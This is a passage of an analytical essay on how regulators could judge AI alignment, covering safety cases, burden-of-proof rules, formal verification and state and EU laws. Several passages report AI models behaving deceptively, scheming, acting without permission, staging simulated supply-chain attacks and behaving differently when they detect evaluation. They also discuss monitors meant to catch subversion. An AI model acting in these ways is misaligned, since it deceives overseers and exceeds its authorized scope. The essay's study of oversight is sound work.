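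Leveson has praised a different kind of program, the US Navy's SUBSAFE. After the submarine *Thresher* sank in 1963, the Navy began requiring documented, checkable evidence for every part that keeps water out of a submarine or lets it surface in an emergency. The Navy had lost 16 submarines outside combat between 1915 and 1963, about one every three years. It has lost one since, the *Scorpion* in 1968, which SUBSAFE had not certified. Submarines improved in other ways too, but this record is much harder to attribute to luck than the offshore record. However, SUBSAFE deals with a narrow, physical property, and its engineers know how to tell whether a weld is sound.

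Defenders of safety cases reply that Haddon-Cave himself wanted to keep them, though he proposed calling them "risk cases" and making them shorter and easier to understand. The Nimrod case also had no outside regulator to challenge it, since the Ministry of Defence was supervising its own aircraft. Britain created a separate Military Aviation Authority in 2010 in response to his review. Some researchers now want authors to record and answer "defeaters", the reasons why each step in the argument might be wrong. Detailed rules don't remove the bias either. Boeing certified the 737 MAX, whose two crashes killed 346 people, under a far more prescriptive system, and its engineers still made mistaken assumptions about how quickly pilots would react to a fault.

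I find the point about outside challenge the most convincing of these, but it makes goal-based regulation depend heavily on the challenger.

An inspector who knows less about the system than its designer needs either enough knowledge to find the flaw or enough authority to withhold approval until someone else does.

### Safety cases for AI systems

Safety cases later spread to hospitals, railways and self-driving cars, and in 2024 researchers proposed them for frontier AI. In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) argued that developers should be able to explain why they think their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy. They used "safe enough" interchangeably with "does not pose unacceptable risk", so a reader still needed to know which risks were unacceptable. They also acknowledged that it was largely unclear what such a safety case would look like.

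Anthropic published three sketches of safety cases in the same year. It cautioned that a full case could run to hundreds of pages and that a mathematical guarantee of an AI system's safety in the real world was probably infeasible. It wrote that a case should ideally end in a bound on the probability of catastrophe.

Feakins, Habli and Morgan, of the University of York, think this research uses the term "safety case" but too little of the method behind it. Researchers justify using safety cases for AI by citing the record of safety cases in other dangerous industries. Feakins and colleagues argue that this record doesn't support safety cases for AI if developers leave out the techniques those industries use.

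Their main complaint is that most of the AI proposals concentrate on the decision to deploy a finished model, and treat the model as safe because testers could not find anything wrong with it. Engineers in other industries instead begin a safety case when they begin the design and keep it up to date until they retire the system. Aircraft engines are safe because of decisions engineers made throughout development, and firing a bird into an engine is only one of many checks on those decisions. An AI developer that followed this practice would have to justify its choice of training data and rewards, as well as report how the finished model behaved.

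Feakins and colleagues also found problems in the arguments. In one published template, the claim that an AI system poses no risk of a novel cyberattack rests directly on evidence, without an argument for why that evidence is enough. Other proposals count only catastrophic harm, which one defines as thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage. Feakins and colleagues ask whether a wrongly specified goal becomes a hazard only when it could do that much damage, and who decides. None of the alignment safety cases they surveyed had gone through formal peer review.

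Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research made a criticism similar to Leveson's in 2025. He argued that companies should publish risk reports instead of safety cases, because he expected safety cases to make people reason worse. Feakins and colleagues reply that his objection applies to cases that merely confirm a decision, which Haddon-Cave called "paper safety". They argue that a proper case collects evidence about risks throughout development.

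### A safety case for deceptive alignment

To show how they would do it, Feakins and colleagues sketched a safety case with the top-level claim that a frontier AI system does not lead to catastrophic impact. Their two example dangers are a model helping somebody make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves as its developers want during training and testing but has different aims that it would act on later.

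For each danger, the argument is divided into controls during development, at deployment and afterwards. Each of these is broken down into more specific claims, which must be supported by references to data or results, not by further claims. The evidence in the sketch comes from existing research, including work on monitoring for deceptive alignment and an automated auditing tool called Petri. Before writing the argument, the developer assesses the risks, removes the dangers it can, reduces the others, and records what remains for a named "risk owner" to accept or reject.

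The sketch makes gaps easier to see. If a developer had evidence about deployment but none about whether training rewarded deception, one branch of the diagram would have no evidence at its end. But although the sketch shows where evidence belongs, it has no rule for deciding when a branch has enough. Feakins and colleagues describe an experiment by OpenAI and Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, in which a training method reduced scheming from over 10% to under 1%. They suggest that the developer might accept the remainder as residual risk. Whether it should do so depends on how much harm the remaining cases could do and whether the model schemes less in real work or only in tests.

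ALARP is of limited help with catastrophic AI risks. Feakins and colleagues note that if a model had even a negligible chance of causing an existential catastrophe, the severity of the harm would appear to be infinite. They suggest that ALARP eases this problem because a developer may stop reducing a risk when further precautions would cost grossly more than they achieve. But what a precaution achieves depends on the severity of the harm it prevents. If the explosion in the valve example did infinite harm, no price for the valve would be disproportionate, and the operator could never stop adding precautions because of their cost. A regulator could use ALARP for a catastrophic AI risk only after giving the harm a finite value and estimating how much each precaution reduces its probability.

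### Borrowing from biological plausibility

*Alignment Plausibility* (Williams, Zannone and Mateen, 2026) proposes that developers of AI for healthcare adopt a kind of argument from medicine rather than engineering. When a company applies to sell a new health product, it usually explains why the product should work. The maker of a cuffless blood-pressure monitor, for example, might show how the light signal the monitor reads tracks blood flow. Such an argument establishes biological plausibility. Under the proposal, developers would make a similar argument about alignment.

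The argument has three parts, modeled on how society supervises therapists. The developer specifies the values the system should follow, trains the system toward them, and monitors it in use for drift and slow-developing harm. For example, the specification for TheraGPT, a fictional therapy product, might require it to challenge a patient's distorted belief gently instead of agreeing with it. The developer would then show how training rewarded this and how monitoring would detect a patient becoming dependent on the product over several months. If monitoring found a problem, the developer would have to revise the specification or the training.

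Williams and colleagues distinguish three claims a safety case can make: that a model is incapable of causing harm, that outside controls prevent it from doing so, or that people can trust it not to cause harm even though it could. A therapy product can't make the first claim, because any system that talks to vulnerable people can hurt them. Filters aren't enough to support the second, because they catch single dangerous messages but miss harm that builds up over many conversations. That leaves the third, which is a claim about alignment, and Williams and colleagues acknowledge that it is the one the field is least equipped to support.

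Williams and colleagues don't prescribe any metrics. The developer would choose its measures and build its argument, although regulators might specify kinds of evidence and minimum expectations. The threshold for a sufficient argument would rise as the science improved. They concede that biological plausibility rests on mature physiology and pharmacology, and that alignment has no science of comparable depth. They see this as a reason to adopt the standard now, because it would put pressure on developers to create that science.

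Medicine's own experience is a reason for caution. Doctors in the 1980s knew that patients with irregular heartbeats after a heart attack were more likely to die, and they had drugs that suppressed the irregular beats, so it was plausible that the drugs would save lives. In the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, 63 of the 755 patients who took encainide or flecainide died, compared with 26 of the 743 who took a placebo. Doctors had drawn the wrong conclusion from a well-evidenced mechanism, and they found out because they had a controlled trial with an outcome anyone could count. Williams and colleagues do ask for evidence from before and after deployment as well as a plausible rationale, but a regulator cannot work out from the analogy with medicine how much of that evidence to demand.

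### OpenAI's safety cases for training

In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. The company called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that it would be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

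The guidelines cover technical safeguards, operational practices and incident investigation. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, they call for developers to track whether models recognize tests, set thresholds for blocking a run, and keep tamper-proof records of what agents do. They apply to training with reinforcement learning but not to deployment, which is almost the reverse of the gap that Feakins and colleagues found in earlier proposals.

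Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, reviewed the guidelines in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. They include written dissents, approval by the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and a check that the list of residual risks is complete. The dissents directly address confirmation bias. Mowshowitz was uneasy about relying on lists of risks and doubted that following every guideline would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system, though he thought it would be a great improvement.

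By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described safety cases as a process the company had introduced. An internal advisory group may review the company's decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them. The organization that wants to use the system also accepts the safety case, so this arrangement is closer to the one that failed for the Nimrod than to the one for North Sea platforms.

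OpenAI has brought in some outside challenge. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz describes agreements that the company signed with four assessors on November 16. One of them, Apollo Research, will have six people working inside OpenAI for four months to assess four claims:

- training did not incentivize subversion
- strong evaluations and attempts to provoke subversion do not elicit it
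- models have not attempted subversion during internal use
- monitors could detect the reasoning behind subversion

An assessor can test these claims more easily than a general claim that the model is aligned. A single log entry could disprove the third. But two competent assessors could disagree about whether an evaluation was "strong" enough to count under the second. Apollo can publish unfavorable findings, although OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information. Apollo also needs OpenAI's formal confirmation to publish what employees say, unless it can establish the point independently. Unlike HSE, which can stop a platform from operating, Apollo cannot stop a training run.

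### What goal-based regulators rely on

Whether this approach can work for alignment depends on what goal-based regulators use to judge a safety argument. European railway law gives a useful account of what they use. Under a 2013 EU regulation, a company that makes a significant change to a railway can justify accepting a risk by following recognized codes of practice, comparing the new system with a similar one already in use, or estimating the risk explicitly and comparing it with a criterion.

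British regulators also rely heavily on codes. HSE's guidance on the 1992 offshore regulations, for example, set a limit of 1 in 1,000 per year on the chance of losing the refuge where workers would shelter from a fire. ONR's inspectors have standards to apply even to software, though they, like their counterparts in aviation, have no reliable failure rate for a complicated program. They ask whether the developer followed appropriate standards and whether independent specialists have examined and tested the finished software.

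Alignment has no such codes. Feakins and colleagues say that engineers in other fields derive their safety requirements from established regulations and standards, and that the lack of these is one of the most significant challenges for AI safety cases. They also criticize a proposal to turn AI safety cases into hard standards, because goal-based regulation depends on flexibility. The two positions are compatible, but together they imply that flexible judgment works best when it has standards to draw on. OpenAI appears to agree, writing in a post quoted in Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks* that standards can create "shared definitions of high-quality evidence".

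Comparison with an existing system is more promising. In September, OpenAI canceled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after finding that it was more deceptive than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, and that it went ahead with tasks without asking permission. The company decided this without an agreed alignment standard, which counts against step 2. A regulator with the same results could have reached the same conclusion. Accepting a model by comparison is harder than rejecting one. The railway rules require the older system to have proved acceptably safe in use and to work under similar conditions. A new frontier model can usually do things that its predecessor could not, and people give it different work. And if nobody has established that the predecessor was aligned, a new model that does equally well on the tests may share its faults.

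Explicit estimates need data on failures. Since the 1980s, offshore companies have pooled records of how often pumps, valves and detectors fail, so an inspector can challenge a figure that looks too low. Alignment lacks such records, as Navaie pointed out. Incident reports are accumulating quickly, but each new model is a different system from those in earlier reports.

Supporters of goal-based regulation could point to Britain's nuclear inspectors, who judged reactors for almost two decades without published criteria. Britain began licensing commercial reactors around 1960, but the inspectors did not publish their first assessment principles until 1979, and those principles grew partly out of their earlier judgments. This is good evidence that regulators can start before they have published criteria. But inspectors in 1960 could calculate how a reactor would heat up if its coolant failed,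 and they could require thick steel and concrete where the calculations were uncertain. Nobody can yet calculate from a model's weights what it will do in an unfamiliar situation.

Goal-based regulators therefore still use criteria, even though they have no fixed list of evidence. That weakens the view as an answer to step 2, but safety cases still have an important use. A safety case commits the developer to a particular argument, which makes it easier for an inspector to spot a missing item and reject the case. For example, seeing that BAE had left 70% of the Nimrod's hazards open or unclassified didn't require a standard for aircraft fires.

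Regulators could also accept some AI safety cases that make claims about something other than alignment. OpenAI wrote in November that it "cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm", so it relies heavily on isolating models from the internet during training. Security engineers have standards for isolating computers and long experience of how isolation fails. An inspector could use both to judge a claim that a model cannot reach the internet, without deciding whether the model would behave well if it did.

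## The view that a system counts as unverified until its developer proves otherwise

The burden of proof determines who must produce evidence and who loses if it is missing, so it decides the outcome when an official still has doubts about a developer's file. People who would place this burden on developers reject step 1 of the argument, which says that finding a model unverified means finding that required evidence is missing. They want the law to treat every frontier model as unverified from the start, so the regulator would not need to make a finding.

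Congress made this kind of change to the rules for new chemicals in 2016. Under the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, a company notified the Environmental Protection Agency and could begin production after 90 days unless the agency acted, even if officials knew too little to object. The company must now wait until the agency decides whether the chemical poses an unreasonable risk, so missing information counts against the manufacturer. Makers of new drugs have carried a similar burden for much longer.

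### Who would put the burden on developers

In *Affirmative safety*, Wasil, Clymer and colleagues (2024) make the fullest case for doing this with AI. They argue that developers should have to show that their activities keep risks below thresholds set by a regulator, even when there is no clear evidence of danger. Their illustrative thresholds include 1 in 100,000 for AI systems escaping human control and 1 in 1,000 for an extreme concentration of power, but they don't specify a time period. If the first were a yearly limit for each developer, ten developers who only just met it would together create a risk of about 1 in 10,000 per year.

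The developer's evidence could cover the model's behavior, internal workings or training, along with the company's security, safety culture and emergency plans. In the most demanding example, perhaps 100 models all behave identically on the chosen inputs, but an unknown number have learned to ignore instructions when they infer that the evaluator is not paying attention. The developer must identify those models from their internals alone. Wasil and colleagues conceded that research on model internals had not yet produced findings that could meaningfully strengthen a safety argument.

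An earlier proposal, Miotti and Wasil's *Taking control* (2023), would prohibit AI development above a certain amount of computing power unless the developer gave affirmative evidence of safety. It cites the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 0.1% limit on the risk from reactors, which Wasil and colleagues later explained means 0.1% of certain other risks that Americans already face. The commission could therefore start from known death rates, but nobody has a comparable baseline for misalignment. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) also puts the burden on developers, but points out that governments would need their own capacity to evaluate developers' claims.

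Some licensing proposals take a similar approach. In 2023, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed that an independent body license the developers of sophisticated general-purpose models. Their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025 would instead bar developers from deploying advanced systems unless they took part in a federal evaluation program. The bill would require developers only to undergo evaluation, which is a lighter burden than having to pass it.

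The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, goes further than any of these. Its leaders, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, argued in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that current methods produce systems with goals nobody chose, and that humanity would not get a second chance if it failed to align a superintelligence. On this view, no evidence a developer could submit today would be enough. In November 2025, MIRI's governance researchers proposed an international agreement, led by the United States and China, that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations. By common estimates, OpenAI used about 20 times that much to train GPT-4.

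### Why rejecting a model takes less evidence than approving one

Supporters of the default can point out that rejecting a model requires less knowledge than approving one. A regulator can reject a model for an observed failure without knowing what would qualify it, just as it can refuse a file that lacks a necessary item.

Suppose the developer of the coding agent claims that the agent leaves its scope at most once in 10,000 tasks. If the agent leaves its scope three times in a test of 1,000 tasks, an official can reject the claim, because if it were true, three or more violations would occur in only about one in 6,500 such tests. To support the claim with 95% confidence, the developer would need about 30,000 tasks without a violation, and those tasks would have to resemble the agent's real work.

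Evaluation awareness widens the asymmetry between passed and failed tests, because it weakens the evidence from a pass but usually not from a failure. Transformer reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was "remarkably aware of being evaluated". However, a model might treat a contrived scenario as fiction and misbehave only because the scene seems to call for it. An official who relies on a failed test therefore also has to check the test itself, though that is easier than proving that a model will never fail.

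The asymmetry justifies holding back a model with no known failures only if wrongly approving a model is much worse than wrongly refusing one. Let *p* be the probability that the model is dangerously misaligned, *L* the loss if the regulator approves it anyway, and *B* the benefit people lose if the regulator refuses a sound model. Refusing is better on average when *pL* > (1 − *p*)*B*. If *L* is 10,000 times *B*, the regulator should refuse whenever *p* exceeds about 1 in 10,000. If *L* is only ten times *B*, that threshold rises to about 9%. Much of the disagreement between MIRI and its critics is about *p* and *L*, and a regulator that sets a rule on the burden of proof takes a side on both.

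### OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra

In the clearest recent rejection of a frontier model, OpenAI canceled the release of its own GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorized scope and on how it told users what it had done (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). The model had done worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, which Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* says were not identified.

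Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* also reports an improvement in the new model, which was less prone to "model laziness", or slackening when a task becomes difficult. It says OpenAI had to weigh this persistence against the risk of unauthorized actions. Persistence plausibly increases that risk, since an agent that keeps trying after it is blocked is more likely to look for a way around the restriction.

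OpenAI's decision to reject GPT-6.1 is good evidence for the asymmetry, because OpenAI could make it without an agreed standard. It is much weaker evidence for presuming that every model is unverified. OpenAI rejected GPT-6.1 because it had assessed the model and found faults. The baseline was GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had already released although nobody had proved it aligned. A law that presumed every model unverified would have held back both models.

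OpenAI wrote that GPT-6 Astra was less likely overall than the older GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions. But the UK's AI Security Institute found Astra more likely than Sol to carry out unauthorized supply-chain attacks in simulations, according to Mint. In such an attack, the attacker tampers with software that other people install. Both findings can be correct because the tests were different, but a regulator comparing the two models would have had to decide which tests to rely on.

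OpenAI also chose the tests, decided what counted as passing, and could have released GPT-6.1 anyway. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reported that the company released GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17. A regulator who placed the burden of proof on OpenAI would have first asked for the new model's results on the two evaluations where GPT-6.1 had done worse.

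### The strictest account of what would discharge the burden

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) describes a quantitative safety guarantee that a developer might offer instead of test results. The guarantee rests on three components. A world model describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification states the property the system should have. A verifier then establishes that the system satisfies the specification according to the world model, through a formal proof, a bound on a probability or some comparable assurance.

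For the claim that the coding agent cannot alter a customer's live database, the world model would describe the computers, accounts and permissions involved, and what each command does to them. The specification would be that no record in the live database changes. The verifier would have to show that no sequence of commands available to the agent would change one. Unlike 1,000 clean runs, such a proof would cover commands that no tester had thought of.

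Dalrymple and colleagues require the world model to include every future effect relevant to the specification and, where feasible, to err on the side of caution. For example, the model might include the assumption that any script the agent writes will run with the widest permissions on the network. If a nightly server could run the agent's scripts and reach the database, the proof would then fail, and the developer would discover the flaw before a customer did.

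The most serious objection is that the guarantee holds only if the world model is right. If the verifier proves that the chance of a violation is at most *ε* according to the model, and the chance that the model has left out something important is *δ*, the real chance of a violation could be as high as *ε* + *δ*. If *ε* is one in a million and *δ* is 1%, the developer can promise only that the chance of a violation is at most about 1%. Andrew Dickson made a version of this objection in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), arguing that nobody has models of the physical world detailed enough to support strong guarantees about what AI does in it. The specification raises a similar difficulty, because nobody knows how to write "does nothing that its user would object to" in a formal language.

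Supporters reply that a world model doesn't have to describe the whole world. Dalrymple and colleagues say the detail it needs depends on the specification and the use. Wasil and colleagues add that people can verify a formal argument that is too complicated for them to understand, so AI systems could write proofs that much simpler programs would check. Neither reply reduces *δ* for a general-purpose model, because people will use it in settings nobody has modeled.

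Research in 2026 has concentrated on learning world models from data instead of writing them by hand. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) argues that agents should learn models that engineers can analyze formally, and cites earlier work on learning world models with a measurable error. Measuring the error would help with *δ*, but only in situations like those where it was measured. Yu surveyed the field in *Towards Safe World Models* (October 2026) and concluded that predictive accuracy alone does not show that a world model is safe. Errors can also enter through observations, memory, planning or execution, and later updates can preserve them. For now, a developer might meet the burden of proof in this way for a narrow claim about computers and permissions, but not for the alignment of a frontier model.

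### Digital controls in nuclear plants

For decades, US nuclear regulators have dealt with a burden of proof that applicants could not meet directly. A reactor has redundant channels that monitor it and shut it down in an emergency. If the channels are digital and run the same software, one programming mistake can disable all of them at once, which engineers call a common-cause failure.

*How the NRC modernized its digital I&C infrastructure* (Benner and Arndt, 2021) explains that engineers could test an analog system on a limited sample of inputs because physics predicts how it behaves between them. In a digital system, a minor error can cause unexpected behavior at a single point that nobody tested, so testing could not rule out such errors. From 1997, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) therefore paid more attention to how carefully the developer had worked.

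The NRC did have criteria. A 1993 policy required applicants to analyze each possible common-cause failure. If one could disable a safety function, the applicant had to provide a different way to perform that function that was unlikely to fail for the same reason. Companies complained that they could not predict how the NRC would apply its rules. An industry panel raised this with the commissioners in 2006, and years later many companies still told the commissioners that they hesitated to propose digital upgrades, according to Benner and Arndt. This suggests that uncertainty discouraged applications, but it doesn't show how long approvals took.

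In 2022, the NRC's staff asked the commissioners to let applicants use more risk-based arguments. But Dorman (2022), in *Expansion of Current Policy on Potential Common-Cause Failures*, wrote that for the most safety-critical equipment, the staff still could not approve a case that relied on good design to make a common-cause failure less likely. There was too little experience to estimate that likelihood reliably. An applicant could instead use a cautious upper estimate of the failure's probability and show that the added risk to the plant was small. The NRC released the commissioners' decision, *SRM-SECY-22-0076* (2023), in May 2023. In *Guidance for Addressing Common Cause Failure* (2023), NEI, the industry's trade association, welcomed the new approaches the decision allowed. By February 2025, plant operators had begun more extensive upgrades, according to the NRC's *Modernizing the Regulatory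 Infrastructure for Digital I&C*.

The NRC could refuse to accept a claim simply because nobody knew how to quantify it, and supporters of the default want the same for AI. This was tolerable because applicants had another route to approval. An AI developer could follow a similar route by assuming that its model is misaligned and showing that the controls around it would still prevent serious harm. However, Dorman notes that digital systems increase reliability and bring safety benefits, so a plant that cautiously kept its old equipment was not necessarily safer.

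### The Boeing 787's batteries

When aviation rules don't adequately cover a new design, the FAA can write "special conditions" for that aircraft. Boeing told the agency in 2004 that it planned to use lithium-ion batteries in the 787. The FAA found its battery rules inadequate and in 2007 issued nine requirements that Boeing had to show it met. The second required the design to "preclude the occurrence of self-sustaining, uncontrolled increases in temperature or pressure", as later quoted by the US National Transportation Safety Board. The FAA wrote this criterion for an unfamiliar technology in about three years, without waiting for an industry standard.

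Boeing estimated that a 787 battery cell would vent (release gas or fluid) about once in 10 million flight hours. On January 7, 2013, a battery caught fire in a 787 parked in Boston, and nine days later another failed in flight over Japan. Cells had vented in both. The NTSB's *Auxiliary Power Unit Battery Fire* (2014) found that the fleet had flown less than 52,000 hours by then, which works out to about one event per 26,000 hours, almost 400 times the predicted rate. If the prediction had been right, the chance of two or more events in that time would have been about 1 in 74,000. Japan's investigators, the JTSB, later counted three events in under 250,000 hours, about 120 times the predicted rate.

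The estimate came from about 14,000 industrial cells from the same manufacturer, GS Yuasa, none of which had failed. If each had run for one year, that would be more than 120 million hours of operation, so the sample was not obviously too small. But GS Yuasa's analysis did not compare how the industrial and aircraft cells were used or the environments they operated in.

Boeing also relied on a single test in which GS Yuasa drove a nail through one cell to cause a short circuit. Only that cell vented. The test was done at an ordinary temperature, and the battery was not electrically grounded, although it would be in the aircraft. When investigators repeated the test at the battery's maximum operating temperature, still without grounding, every cell vented.

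The FAA knew that a development battery had caught fire in 2006 and that another had vented in 2009. The companies redesigned the battery each time and carried on. The asymmetry argument would have been a reason to stop until Boeing could show that a short circuit in one cell would not spread, but an observed failure disqualifies a design only if someone is willing to treat it as disqualifying. FlightGlobal quotes the NTSB as blaming both Boeing's design requirements and the FAA's failure to notice what was wrong with them.

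Boeing had the burden of proof throughout, and the FAA still accepted inadequate evidence. Putting that burden on AI developers ensures that they submit evidence, but someone still has to judge it well.

### When nobody can pass

The main objection to this default is that it becomes a ban if no developer can meet the burden of proof. MIRI accepts this and openly argues for a halt. The objection is harder to answer for people who present the default as ordinary risk management, because the reactors and aircraft they cite as precedents can pass licensing.

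A ban of this kind lasts only as long as politicians support it. In 1976, California prohibited new nuclear plants until the federal government approved a proven way to dispose of their most radioactive waste permanently. Almost fifty years later, the condition was still unmet and the law was still in force, though approval had seemed likely to come soon. Wisconsin repealed its restrictions in 2016 and Kentucky did so in 2017, although the country still had no permanent repository. A ban on frontier models would face stronger pressure, since the companies are worth far more and rival countries could continue developing such models.

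The regulator still has to give reasons under this default. An American agency that denies an application must generally state its grounds, and a court can overturn a decision that the agency has not adequately explained. If the coding agent's developer submits nothing, the official need only say that the developer has not met its burden, but the official would have to explain why 30,000 clean runs, an outside evaluation and a proof that the agent cannot reach the live database fall short.

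Some explanations would concern the file itself, for example that the agent could tell the runs were tests, and the developer could respond to those. But if the official's reason is that nobody yet knows how to show that a model is aligned, it applies to every developer, and no improvement to the file would help. The official is then enforcing a ban, and a legislature should have debated and adopted it as a ban.

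## The view that law should test conduct and capability instead of alignment

Regulators might not need to decide whether a model is aligned, because they can check what its developer does, what the model can do, and what has already gone wrong. People who want to base the law on these things reject step 5 of the argument, the claim that regulators need to find a model unverified before they can hold it back. An official who can't tell whether the coding agent is aligned could still fine its developer for skipping a promised test, require tighter security because the agent is good at breaking into computers, or investigate after it deletes a customer's records.

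### Why some people would leave alignment out

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make the broadest case for this view in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to spread over decades, as electricity did, because organizations change slowly. They also doubt that a model's good behavior is much of a defense, because harm often depends on information the model lacks. A request for a persuasive email looks the same whether the sender works in marketing or wants to steal passwords, but the recipient's email filter may still block the phishing email. They argue that businesses will try a system on minor tasks before trusting it with important ones, so serious misalignment should show up early. They recommend policies that would be useful however AI develops, such as incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers.

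In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argued that the law should apply to companies that spend very large sums on developing AI, instead of to individual models above a certain size. A company may replace its best model several times a year, and some dangers, such as the theft of a model's weights, depend mostly on how the company operates. Inspectors who understood a company's security and release decisions could apply that knowledge to every model it made.

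*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, defends an approach that *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) first outlined. Under this approach, companies design their own risk management, because they have much of the expertise. They disclose the evidence behind it, and government bodies check their claims. Singer and colleagues see California's law mainly as a way to collect evidence for later laws, since rules made too early might entrench policies that don't work. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, one of the writers, has since moved to Anthropic, and Ball, an adviser on the report, has moved to OpenAI, both of which the law regulates.

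### What the laws ask a developer to show

Three American states have passed laws of this kind, and the European Union has a code of practice that developers can follow to comply with its AI Act.

| Law or code | What a large developer must produce | Who sets the pass mark | What officials can do about a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | A published safety framework and a report with each new model | The developer | Sue for up to $1 million |
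| New York's RAISE Act | The same, plus a disclosure statement filed with the state | The developer | Sue for up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations |
| Illinois's SB 315 | The same as California, plus an independent audit every year from 2028 | The developer | Seek civil penalties |
| EU code, safety chapter | A framework with measurable risk tiers and a report on each model | The developer, which must justify its choice to the EU's AI Office | Under the AI Act, fine the developer or restrict or recall the model |

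SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and most of its duties apply to developers with yearly revenue above $500 million. *California SB 53* (2025), in AGORA's archive of AI laws, defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve help with weapons of mass destruction, certain crimes committed without human oversight, or a model evading the control of its developer or user.

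The law therefore defines the harm, but the developer decides which capabilities would make that harm possible and which protections are adequate. The developer must publish summaries of its assessments by the time it releases a model, but it doesn't need anyone's approval. If it violates its own framework, the state's attorney general can sue. The maximum penalty for a violation is less than 0.2% of annual revenue for any company large enough to be subject to it. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that the state has no systematic way to verify compliance and would have to rely on whistleblowers, journalists and the attorney general's suspicions.

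New York's legislature originally went further, passing a bill in June 2025 that prohibited developers from deploying a model that would create an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm. This set a legal threshold for deployment, although a vague one. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December, she wrote that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, closely follows California's law and has no such prohibition. Developers must file a disclosure statement before operating a frontier model in the state, but it covers the company's owners and contacts, not the model's safety. The state's Department of Financial Services might use its broad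 rulemaking power to make the frameworks more specific.

Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, or SB 315, adds the outside check that California lacks. From 2028, a large developer must hire an auditor with no financial interest in it and give the auditor access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit. The auditor reports whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the law, which requires developers to follow their own frameworks.

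Suppose the coding agent's developer promises to run 1,000 tests and release the agent only if it leaves its scope in fewer than 1% of them. If the auditor confirms that the tests took place and that the agent left its scope nine times, the developer has kept its promise. The auditor doesn't have to decide whether 1% was a sensible limit. SB 315 also requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards". Accountants have such standards for checking whether a company followed its procedures, but auditors of frontier AI companies don't have them yet. California legislators have proposed bills on who might do such work, including SB 813 and AB 1405.

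Politics helps explain why the states let developers set the pass mark. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS, found that the strictest state bills failed, while modest ones that mirrored industry practice became law. Legislators in California and New York removed requirements for outside evaluation before their bills became law. They may have left out a pass mark because it was too unpopular, so these laws are weak evidence that setting one in law is impossible.

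### Risk acceptance in the EU code

The safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is voluntary. Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that developers may show in other ways that they comply with the AI Act. But the Commission has been able to enforce the act itself since August 2026.

A developer that follows the code must decide whether a model's risks are acceptable before going ahead. It always considers four risks: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control and harmful manipulation. For each, it defines measurable risk tiers, including at least one that the model has not reached. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) quotes the rule that developers must define tiers by what a model can do, and may also consider its propensities, meaning what it tends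 to do. The developer then tests the model, adds a safety margin and decides whether each risk, and the overall risk, is acceptable. If not, it must add protections and reassess the model, or hold it back.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, shows how a capability test might work in its *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025). In one version, a model reaches a tier for cyberattacks when it succeeds half the time on security challenges that would take a typical human expert eight hours. But METR warns that the code doesn't prescribe this tier or its protections, and that the protections may be insufficient.

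Unlike the American laws, the code requires developers to address alignment. It describes loss of control as humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, and lists misalignment among the possible causes. The AI Office could therefore reject a framework that ignored misalignment. It would find it harder to reject a framework in which the developer assessed misalignment and judged the result acceptable, because the code has no measure for deciding how much misalignment is acceptable. Officials would have to judge the developer's reasons, much as a British inspector judges a safety case.

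### Australia's plan and the White House accord

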